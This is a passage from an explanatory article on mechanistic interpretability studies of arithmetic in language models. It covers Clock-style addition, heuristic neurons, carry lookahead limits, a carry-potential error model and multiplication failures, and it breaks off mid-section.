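*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* provides the most detailed evidence for a full-size language model. It follows sums of two numbers below 100 through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0. Each attention layer has 16 units called heads, and 20 of the 448 heads account for 84% of the heads' total contribution. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the waves for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the waves for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert those waves into logits for the answer.

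Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this by replacing the hidden state at the equals sign with the output of the nine-term helix formula for a + b. At some layers, this preserved the answer better than replacing the state with a PCA summary that used 27 directions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J got 80% of the test sums right when they held all but about 1% of its neurons at their average. When they replaced the inputs of the remaining 1% with a formula made of waves in the two numbers and their sum, the network kept roughly 75% of that performance. The most common periods in the neurons were 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same as in the stored numbers.

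Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate where it forms the products, which is the most important step. Some tiny networks add on circles by a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm, so finding the waves for a + b doesn't show how a network computed them. The evidence is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the formula for a + b recovered less of the answer. Llama's gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two separately computed values, may allow other methods.

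The identities are exact, but GPT-J got only 80.5% of these sums right. The errors must therefore come from how the network approximates the method, or from something else it does alongside it.

### A last digit and an estimate of size

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, computes 36 + 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using a large set of features. Each feature is active on only a small share of inputs, and many have a recognizable meaning. They then mapped which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

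"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. This works like one entry in the table of single-digit sums that children memorize. The other path is imprecise and combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum of about 92. Together the two paths favor 95.

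In simplified form, the answer is the number with the right last digit that is closest to the size estimate. The fast and slow circles of a stored number combine in the same way. If the last digit is 5 and the estimate is 92, the nearest candidates are 85, 95 and 105. They are 7, 3 and 13 away, so the answer is 95.

If the estimate had been 88 instead, the model would have written 85, which is 3 away, rather than 95, which is 7 away. The answer changes from 95 to 85 when the estimate falls below 90, the midpoint. The last digit would still be right, but the answer would be ten too small, and at temperature zero the model would normally repeat it on every attempt. This error is hypothetical, as Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95.

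GPT-J does make errors of this size. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too small by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too large by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether forgotten carries could explain the answers that were too small. Such errors should be concentrated in sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, but they found no significant concentration there.

Another explanation may lie in GPT-J's logits, which rise and fall with a period of 10 across the possible answers, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly. The logits also slope gently downward as the numbers grow, which favors the smaller of two close candidates. This fits the size of the errors and their tendency to be too small, though Kantamneni and Tegmark did not confirm it with an intervention.

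An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku gives causal evidence for the last-digit path. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also became active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the Anthropic researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses the same entry in its addition table for tasks that aren't written as sums.

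Claude 3.5 Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. Given (4 + 5) * 3, it correctly wrote 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted 9 as the output, but they also supplied the 9 for the multiplication. Other features, which responded to the type of expression, led the model to write 27 instead of 9.

The researchers also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as when the prompt contained only the sum, including the rough estimate near 92. The model's description is partly right, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9 separately. But the model described carrying the 1, whereas the researchers found an estimate of the whole sum.

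Their explanation is that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which describe the school method. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights, a process that leaves no record the model could later access. A user who asks for an explanation after a wrong answer may therefore get a correct description of a procedure that the network did not follow.

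### Many small pushes toward an answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines individual neurons and gives a less orderly account. It describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each respond to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It helps the model compute 226 − 68 = 158, but it can't single out 158 on its own.

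The right answer wins because it fits more of the patterns than its rivals do. Here is how four such neurons could settle 36 + 59, with invented strengths:

| Pattern | Push for 85 | Push for 94 | Push for 95 | Push for 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ends in 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum is odd | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum is between 80 and 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum is between 90 and 110 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
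| Total | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

If the last neuron did not respond to this sum, 85 and 95 would tie at 2.8. A slight bias toward smaller numbers, like the one in GPT-J's logits, would then make the network output 85.

Nikankin and colleagues tested four models and report the most detail on Llama 3 8B. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of its later MLP layers were enough to reproduce most of its behavior on problems it solved correctly. They sorted 91% of these neurons into types such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns. The fit is loose, since a neuron only has to match its pattern on 60% of the inputs they compared. They also chose the list of patterns themselves, as they acknowledge, so a network might organize its neurons by patterns that nobody thought to look for.

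Interventions give better support. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on matching problems and by less on other problems. The model still solved most matching problems because neurons of other types also supported the answer. For individual problems, the researchers then switched off neurons of several matching types at once. Accuracy dropped much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from types that didn't match.

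To find out why the model sometimes fails, the researchers compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The failed problems matched more neurons on average, so a shortage of matches is unlikely to explain the errors. However, the combined push toward the correct answer was slightly weaker in the failures. This only modestly supports the idea that errors arise when the push is too weak, because the difference and the samples were both small. The comparison also left out the push toward wrong answers, and the margin depends on both pushes.

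Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as bare symbols, Python code and short stories. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. The researchers then picked problems that Llama 3 8B solved as code or a story but got wrong as bare symbols, and copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

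So the network had the neurons it needed for the right answer, but in the failed runs they had the wrong activations. The experiment doesn't show what went wrong earlier, because some of the copied activations may already have contained the finished answer. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 onward, and by layer 19 a probe could read the answer from the hidden state more than half the time.

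### Adding months in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it stores the months on a circle of twelve and could in principle find the answer by turning that circle six places. It does the same for weekdays and hours of the day.

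Feucht and colleagues located the addition in MLP layer 18, at the last token position. They searched for a small set of directions in the hidden state that held the sum, then swapped the contents of those directions between prompts. When they inserted the contents from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such transfers worked about as often as the model answers these questions correctly on its own.

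The reverse swap moved the contents from a months question into an ordinary sum. The model then wrote the expected total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never wrote a month. Two questions whose answer was March but whose totals were 3 and 15 gave different numbers. So at that point the network still held the full total and had not yet reduced it to a position in the year.

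When the model named the wrong month, the swap still revealed the correct total in 63% of the interventions. In those cases, the mistake came after the addition. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, the network could get 30 and then fail to convert it to June.

In the layer, 28 neurons, 0.2% of the total, performed most of the addition. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the neurons in the layer except these 28, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes its result to the circle with the same period. Switching off the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the correct answer to the numbers immediately above and below it, which have the wrong parity.

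Some of these neurons also suggest how a network can combine two numbers. Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two factors, and each factor can depend on a different number. In the questions about hours, one neuron's first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product depends on both conditions, and when both hold, the sum also leaves a remainder of 1. In calendar questions, more than half of the 28 neurons have factors that respond to different numbers in this way. The separation is less clean in ordinary sums, where both factors respond to both numbers.

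The researchers could also steer the model toward a chosen total by moving the hidden state around these circles, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The circles clearly affect the answer, but at their normal size they may not be the only thing that determines it.

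### How far the accounts conflict

A neuron that responds to odd sums fits more than one of these descriptions. It is a heuristic in the bag, and it is also part of the wave with period 2. A neuron that responds to sums between 90 and 110 is another heuristic, and it does the job of the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Naganna and colleagues found both sorts in large numbers among the shared addition neurons of Llama 3 8B. On sums written in symbols, they assigned 596 labels for the remainder of the result and 387 for its range, as well as 808 for patterns in its digits. (A neuron can have several labels.)

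The accounts disagree about whether a single general method underlies addition. The Clock algorithm applies the same steps to every pair of numbers, so a network that has learned it properly should also add pairs it has never seen. A bag of heuristics may have gaps where the neurons that should respond to a sum respond weakly. Nikankin and colleagues therefore regard the waves as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

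The evidence favors a mixture of a clean algorithm and unrelated rules. In GPT-J, the wave formula preserved about three quarters of the performance of the most important neurons, more than unrelated rules alone would explain but less than expected from a clean algorithm. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the Clock formula had fitted less well, Feucht and colleagues still found neurons that fall into clear groups by period.

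It is harder to determine how the network computes the last digit. A memorized table and a turn of the period-10 circle give the same result for all hundred pairs of digits, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one the network uses. A table entry should be active for only one pair of digits, while a wave neuron should respond to every pair with varying strength. Anthropic's researchers saw table entries, but they used a method designed to find rarely active features, which may have cut smooth waves into separate pieces.

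A test of that method on a different task shows that the concern is reasonable. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to GPT-2 Small as the model completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had identified neurons that raise the logits of years after the given one and lower those of years before it. The new method also found features that favored later years, but the most influential one favored much the same years regardless of the starting year. Two tools can thus divide one computation into different parts, which may explain some of the disagreement about addition.

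Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, studied models that use a single token for each small number. Both groups caution that a model with one token per digit may need other methods, because it has to gather a number's digits from several positions before it can treat them as one number.

### A sum that a probe could not find

If a network adds by building waves for a + b, a probe at the equals sign should read the last digit of the sum. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, using a version of Llama 3.2 1B that they had trained further on addition. They ran 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 through the model and fitted linear probes to its hidden states. The probes read the last digit correctly 87.0% of the time for the first number and 98.1% for the second, but only 12.7% for the sum, where guessing would have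 given 10%.

Other properties of the sum were nearly as hard to detect. The probes correctly classified sums as odd or even 62.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and got the remainder after division by 5 right 25.4% of the time, against 20%.

Yet this model got 94.44% of its test sums right when the numbers had at most 15 digits, the maximum in its training. The probe result therefore shows only what a linear probe can read at one place in the network, not that the model failed to compute the sum.

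Several explanations could reconcile the two findings. About half of the probed sums have four digits, too many for one token, so the model doesn't need the last digit to write the first token of the answer. That alone can't explain a score so close to chance, because the model does need that digit for the other half. The network might hold the sum in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The choice of layer could matter even more. Barman and colleagues don't specify which layer they probed. Naganna and colleagues found that a linear probe for the complete answer in the original Llama 3.2 1B passed 50% only in the second-to-last of its 16 layers and peaked at 73.3% in the last. They used only problems that the model had solved correctly and whose answers fitted in one token, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a probe of an earlier layer could easily detect both numbers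 but not their sum.

Barman and colleagues also trained a version of the model with extra number features in its input and additional training targets for encoding information about the numbers in its hidden states. The probe could read the last digit of the sum much more reliably in this version, 84.8% of the time, but accuracy on sums of the lengths seen in training rose only from 94.44% to 97.69%. For numbers three or four digits longer than any in training, it still got only 0.10% of the sums right.

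## Carrying as a threshold decision

People adding on paper start with the units, so they already know the carry when they reach the next column. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs the carry into the leading digit before it has written any digits for the columns that produce that carry.

In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, but the answer, 402, starts with a 4. The units add up to 12, which carries a 1 into the tens. That raises the tens from 9 to 10, which carries a 1 into the hundreds. Changing the last digit of 255 from 5 to 2 lowers the units sum to 9 and removes both carries, so the answer, 399, starts with a 3.

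When adding two numbers, you can usually tell whether a column receives a carry by looking only at the column to its right. If the digits there sum to 8 or less, they never produce a carry, and if they sum to 10 or more, they always do. If they sum to 9, they produce a carry only when that column receives one from the column to its own right, which may also sum to 9. With random digits, one column in ten sums to 9, so most long additions include such a column. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that 17% of three-digit sums and 86% of twenty-digit sums contain at least one carry that can't be determined from the adjacent column alone.

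### How many columns the models use

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models determine a carry using only the next column to the right. Under their rule, the network adds the digits in that column and finds the smallest and largest carry the column could produce. If the two are the same, the network uses that carry; otherwise, it picks one at random. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add to 13, which produces a carry of 1 regardless of the units. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and the network would pick at random and get the first digit wrong half the time.

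To test the rule, they gave five groups of 100 three-digit sums to Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all of which write one digit per token. The temperature was 0.1, so chance played almost no part. The table gives the share of sums in which each model wrote the correct first digit:

| Tens column | Units send a carry? | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
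| Below 9 | no | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Below 9 | yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Above 9 | no | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | no | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Exactly 9 | yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |

Almost all the errors occur where the rule predicts, a pattern that Bie and colleagues also found in larger models such as GPT-5. But the models do better on the last two rows than the rule allows. A network with no information about the units would treat 256 + 142 and 246 + 155 alike. If it carried in 70% of such sums, it would be right on 70% of those that need a carry and 30% of those that don't. Whatever the carry rate, the two accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B, so some information about the units reaches the first digit.

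Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states from which Mistral and Gemma 2 generate the hundreds digit. The probes identified the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time at every layer, and did notably better with the tens digit. This fits a short lookahead, though a probe for whether the units carry would have been a more direct test, because the units affect the hundreds digit only through that carry.

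Baeumel and colleagues found causal evidence in Gemma 2 9B by intervening on neurons that earlier work had identified as handling the tens digit of an answer. They copied these neurons' activations from a sum where the tens produce a carry, such as 347 + 482, into a run on a sum where the tens don't, such as 347 + 231. Over 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8 points.

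Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit answer as a single token, got every sum in the two difficult groups right. Errors return when an answer spans two tokens. In sums of two six-digit numbers, Llama 3 70B wrote the correct thousands digit 79% of the time when no column carried, 67% when the hundreds column produced a carry on its own, and 48% when the carry started in the tens and had to pass through the hundreds.

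With more addends, the next column is less informative because the carry into it can be larger. When four numbers are added, that carry can be as large as 3, so a column whose digits sum to 7, 8 or 9 may or may not produce a carry of its own. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that their rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two addends, 87.8% with four and 54.0% with eleven. The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma 2 closely followed this decline, but fell below the calculated values with eight or more addends.

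The calculation treats every possible column total as equally likely, but two random digits sum to 9 far more often than to 0 or 18. With random digits, the next column leaves the carry undetermined 10% of the time for two addends, plus 10 percentage points for each further addend, up to ten addends. That would lower the ceiling to 95% for two addends and 85% for four. Gemma 2 9B got 98.8% of the first digits right with two addends, which is above both the original ceiling and the lower one. The rule describes where errors occur better than how many there are.

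Wang and colleagues found a likely mechanism in Mistral 7B's attention layers. As the model writes a digit, a few heads in the middle layers put most of their weight on the two digits in the next column to the right. When the researchers set those weights to zero in the two most important heads, accuracy on sums with a carry from that column fell from 99% to 35%. In Gemma 7B, the same change lowered accuracy from 99% to 1.5%. The models mostly wrote the current column's total without the carry.

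No head does this well for carries that start further away. In 35556 + 24447, a carry starts in the units and passes through three columns of 9. Mistral got 30% of such sums right, and 80% of sums like 35556 + 24442, which have the same columns of 9 but no carry. The two figures add up to 110%, close to the 100% that a network with no information about the units could reach. Making the heads attend more to the digits where the carry starts raised the 30% only to 42%, so a lack of attention was only part of the problem.

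### Carry potential

A strict limit of one column doesn't explain why the models get partial information from further right. The noisy quantization model, which Wen and colleagues propose, replaces the limit with a continuous quantity. They call it the carry potential, and it measures how much the columns to the right contribute to a given column. If r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the one after that, and so on, the carry potential is

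Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. Take the sum from the start, 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, in which Qwen3-4B wrote a 9 for the seventh digit where an 8 belonged. The six columns to the right make 7, 18, 17, 20, 5 and 10, so

Φ = 0.7 + 0.18 + 0.017 + 0.002 + 0.00005 + 0.00001 = 0.89906

The whole-number part is 0, so the 9 amounts to a false carry.

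Wen and colleagues suppose that the network forms an estimate of Φ that is off by some amount ε, and then rounds the estimate down:

estimated carry = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

An error in the estimate changes the carry only if it moves the estimate past a whole number. At Φ = 1.5, the estimate can be off by 0.4 in either direction and still give a carry of 1. At Φ = 0.98, an error of +0.03 produces a false carry.

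To get a formula, they assume that ε follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ. Write δ for the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(x) for the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The chance of a wrong carry is then

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number under Φ, which lose a carry, and the second covers estimates that reach the whole number above it, which add one. With σ = 0.05, the value that Wen and colleagues fitted for Qwen3-4B, the formula gives:

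| Carry potential | Distance to the nearest whole number | Distance divided by σ | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 | practically none |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2 | 2% (false carry) |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 16% (false carry) |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 34% (false carry) |
| 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 34% (missed carry) |

By this reckoning the opening sum, with a potential of 0.899, was one of the unlucky 2%.

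The formula also explains why some groups in the lookahead experiments are difficult. The potential at the hundreds digit is 0.98 for 256 + 142, just below the threshold, and 1.01 for 246 + 155, just above it. In the longer chains, the potential at the first digit is 1.0003 for 35556 + 24447 and 0.9998 for 35556 + 24442. An estimate would have to be accurate to a few ten-thousandths to tell these two cases apart.

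The formula fits less well in one respect. When the tens make 9 and the units carry, the potential starts at exactly 1.00. When the units don't carry, it is at most 0.99 and often further from the threshold. Errors that average zero should therefore cause more wrong answers in the sums with a carry. Gemma 2 2B shows this pattern, but Mistral and Gemma 2 9B made fewer errors in those sums than in the ones without a carry. These two models seem biased toward carrying when a column is close to the threshold, and the formula has no term for such a bias.

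Wen and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error could result from an earlier one. They grouped the digits by carry potential and plotted the share of digits in each group that were off by one. The errors clustered just below and just above 1 and 2. The error rate fell steeply away from the whole numbers and was flat and lowest around the midpoints between them. The formula fitted the plot with σ ≈ 0.05 and an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than a flat line.

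Other models gave similar curves. Gemma 3 4B had a σ of about 0.07 on ten-digit sums, and Qwen3-8B had a σ of about 0.05 on twelve-digit sums, which are harder. The fits were slightly looser, with an R² of about 0.7.

In Qwen3-4B, σ rose steeply as more numbers were added together, reaching 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At σ = 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5% even at a potential of 0.50, where errors are least likely.

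### Noise without chance

The random term in the formula represents differences between problems, not between attempts at the same problem. The 34% therefore means that the model would get about 34 of a hundred different sums with a potential of 0.98 wrong, and would normally get the same 34 wrong on a second attempt.

A fixed procedure can produce errors that look like this. Suppose a network adds three numbers using only the next column to the right, and substitutes the average value for the digits beyond it. The omitted part of each addend is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so its standard deviation is 0.1/√12, or about 0.029. If the three addends are independent, the sum of their omitted parts has a standard deviation √3 times as large, or 0.05.

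So a deterministic network that looked only at the next column would have the same noise level that Wen and colleagues fitted, and a similar error curve. At a potential of 0.98, it would add a false carry in 32% of sums, compared with 34% in the formula. At 0.95, it would do so in 12.5%, compared with 16%. For three addends, limited lookahead and a noisy estimate are therefore nearly equivalent explanations.

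For four and five addends, however, the same calculation gives 0.058 and 0.065, far below the fitted 0.12 and 0.25, so ignoring distant columns can't be the only source of error. The opening sum is further evidence of this. The next column there adds up to 7, and with three addends at most 2 can be carried in from further right, so that column alone is enough to rule out a carry. A network that applied the lookahead rule correctly would have written the 8.

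Wen and colleagues suggest that attention spreads too thinly over a long prompt and that the network stores several quantities in overlapping patterns. Both would distort the estimate in a way that depends on the digits in the prompt and stays the same from run to run. Their experiments don't separate these causes.

### Evidence from the hidden states

If the network holds something like a carry potential, hidden states should be ordered by it, and states near a whole number should be easier to push across that number, which changes the carry. Wen and colleagues tested this with the intervention described earlier, which pushed hidden states from a 4 toward a 5. In these problems, the column's total before the carry ended in 3, so a carry of 1 gave 4 and a carry of 2 gave 5.

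They also pushed in the opposite direction, turning 5s into 4s. A correct 5 with a potential of 2.36 needed a push of about 0.5, while a wrong 5 with a potential of 1.96 needed only 0.1. Of the two 4s described earlier, the correct one needed the larger push and had a potential of 1.62, and the wrong one was right at the threshold.

Pushing the last hidden state toward the average state for a 5 should favor a 5 regardless of what the direction represents, because that state feeds directly into the logits. The more informative result is that wrong answers changed under a smaller push than correct ones. The published thresholds come from four representative problems, but the hidden states of the other sums with the same column total are also ordered by potential.

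Probes of the final hidden state show which parts of the calculation are easiest to read. For the fifth digit of the answer, simple probes reached these accuracies:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column's own total | 98.6% |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the written digit is correct | 82.4% |

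The probe read the carry less accurately than the last digit of the column's total, even though the carry should be easier to guess, since it has only three possible values in these sums and the digit has ten.

The information appears late and rather suddenly. Up to layer 23 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, probes could hardly read the column's total or the correct digit. At layer 24 both became readable, and the error in the estimated potential dropped. For the carry, the outputs of the attention layers improved in sharper steps than those of the MLP layers, as one would expect if attention collects the digits from the other columns. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports a similar rise in a Llama 3 model on three-digit sums, where probes for the carry improved from about layer 14 and were almost always right from layer 19.

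Wen and colleagues next corrected the model's answers with two probes, one that read the last digit of the column's total and one that estimated the carry potential. They replaced the written digit if it did not match the column's total plus a plausible carry. A carry was plausible if it was the whole-number part of some value within 0.1 of the estimate.

In the opening example, the column's digits are 7, 9 and 2, and their total ends in 8. Suppose the second probe estimated a potential of 0.87. The values within 0.1 of that run from 0.77 to 0.97, so only a carry of 0 is plausible, and the method would replace the 9 with an 8. If the estimate were 0.93, the range would extend to 1.03, so a carry of 1 would also be plausible and the wrong 9 would stay.

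The method raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. It repaired about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged. The share of completely correct sums rose from 28.1% to 32.4%. Without the tolerance of 0.1, the method repaired 44% of the wrong digits but spoiled 6% of the correct ones. Because correct digits far outnumber wrong ones, the net gain was only one percentage point.

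In an ablation, Wen and colleagues replaced one probe's reading at a time with the true value. With both probes and no tolerance, 86.7% of the digits were right. Supplying the true column total raised this to 90.5%, removing less than 30% of the errors, while supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%, removing about 70%. In this model, then, addition within a column is fairly reliable, and most of the errors come from estimating what the other columns contribute.

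The correction is stronger evidence that the carry matters than it is for the carry potential. Both probes were small neural networks that could do some computation themselves, and they were trained on thousands of sums labelled with the true values. A single probe that predicted the correct digit directly did almost as well as the two-probe method on Qwen3-4B (89.1%) and better on Qwen3-8B (95.5% against 94.6%).

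Most of the detailed evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 both use one token per digit, which lets researchers match each hidden state with a single column. In a model with three-digit tokens, the carries inside a token would be mixed with everything else the token encodes. Wen and colleagues read the potential from hidden states but did not trace the full set of attention heads and neurons that compute it.

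The formula also doesn't account for some addition errors. About 7% of the wrong digits in the correction test were off by more than one, and the first and last digits of an answer don't follow the bathtub pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that the formula fits worse than a flat line for multiplication.

### Networks that carry exactly

A transformer can learn to carry without a blurred threshold. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained very small networks from scratch on only addition. With two layers and three attention heads per layer, the networks made at most one error in a million sums, and they also wrote their answers from left to right.

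Quirke and colleagues switched off parts of these networks to work out how they carry. The network sorts each pair of digits into one of three classes: the pair makes 10 or more and always carries, it makes 8 or less and never carries, or it makes 9 and carries only if it receives a carry from its right. In 44444 + 55556, the units make 10 and the other four columns make 9, so the carry runs all the way to the front. The network works this out by combining the classes before it writes the first digit.

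The three classes are separate categories, so a sum with a potential of 0.9998 is no harder than one with 0.5. The number of layers does matter, because an earlier one-layer network got about 99% of its sums right but could pass a carry across only two columns, not three. The training data matters too, and Quirke and colleagues added extra examples of the rare long chains. Their networks' task was also easier than a general language model's, because each network handled only numbers of one fixed length, from five to ten digits.

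Wen and colleagues examined two versions of a specialized addition network from later work by the same group. The incompletely trained version made most of its errors near whole-number potentials, as Qwen3-4B does, and its hidden states formed continuous bridges between neighboring digits. In the fully trained version, the digits formed more isolated clusters. A blurred threshold may therefore be a stage in learning to carry exactly, and a general language model may be less likely to get past it because so little of its training text consists of long sums.

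Training on the difficult cases can also change an existing language model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on sums, 60% of which had long chains of 9s. Half of these had a carry and half did not. When the training set included chains of up to ten columns, the model correctly answered 99.7% of the sums with a four-column carry and 91.7% of those with a ten-column carry.

The model kept its old method for short carries and developed another for long ones. In the new method, one attention head attended directly to the digit where the carry started, using information a second head had collected about the columns in between. When Wang and colleagues switched off the first head, accuracy on four-column carries fell to 52%, but carries from one or two columns away were unaffected. The new method did not extend to chains longer than those the model had trained on. Accuracy dropped sharply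 beyond ten columns, and at twelve the researchers found no attention head with a strong effect on the carry.

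## Why multiplication fails differently

Each column of a sum holds one digit from each number, while a column of a product can hold several products of two digits, each as large as 81. In 99 × 99, each digit of the first number multiplies each digit of the second, giving four partial products, one in the units column, two in the tens and one in the hundreds.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the school method as a short recipe. Number the digits of the two factors from the right as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. Then, for column k:

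sₖ = sum of all products aᵢ · bⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = tₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊tₖ / 10⌋

Here s is the column's own total, r is the carry, t is the running sum and c is the digit of the answer. For 99 × 99 this gives:

| Column | Partial products | Column total | Running sum | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 81 | 81 | 81 | 1 | 8 |
| Tens | 81 + 81 | 162 | 170 | 0 | 17 |
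| Hundreds | 81 | 81 | 98 | 8 | 9 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A model that answers 99 × 99 with only the result, 9801, writes the thousands digit first, and that digit comes entirely from carrying. A rough estimate is often enough to get the first digit right, but products close in size can start with different digits, as 32 × 31 = 992 and 32 × 32 = 1024 do. To be sure of the first digit, the network has to compute the partial products, hold them and add them up in a single pass.

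Multiplication also produces larger carries than addition. The carry potential at the hundreds column, which is what the columns to its right contribute before rounding, is 162/10 + 81/100 = 17.01. In a sum of three numbers, it is always less than 3.

Adding many numbers is harder than adding two, even in theory. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers of fixed depth whose activations have only a few bits each. It proves that such a network can add two n-digit numbers if its hidden states grow in proportion to n². To add many numbers or to multiply, the hidden states must grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. With ordinary precision, a network of reasonable size can do all three tasks. These theorems concern what some choice of weights could compute, and training may never find those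 weights.

A small experiment also points to the summing step. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained small transformers to write out the partial products before answering. The models got the single-digit products and their zeros right but the final sum wrong. The format allowed only one step for that sum, which could have up to nine terms.

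Misreading the question is a much less likely cause. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplication problems as text, images and audio. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where they often failed to multiply them. Accuracy fell as the amount of work rose, measured as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. This measure is 16 for 47 × 36 and 12 for 400 × 300.

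### Errors away from the carry threshold

In *Close enough?*, Bolton and colleagues tested whether the carry formula that Wen and colleagues fitted to addition errors also describes multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit, and used greedy decoding. The prompt contained only the problem, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps.

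On two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B, the formula had an R² of −1.74, so its squared prediction errors totaled 2.74 times those from always predicting the average error rate.

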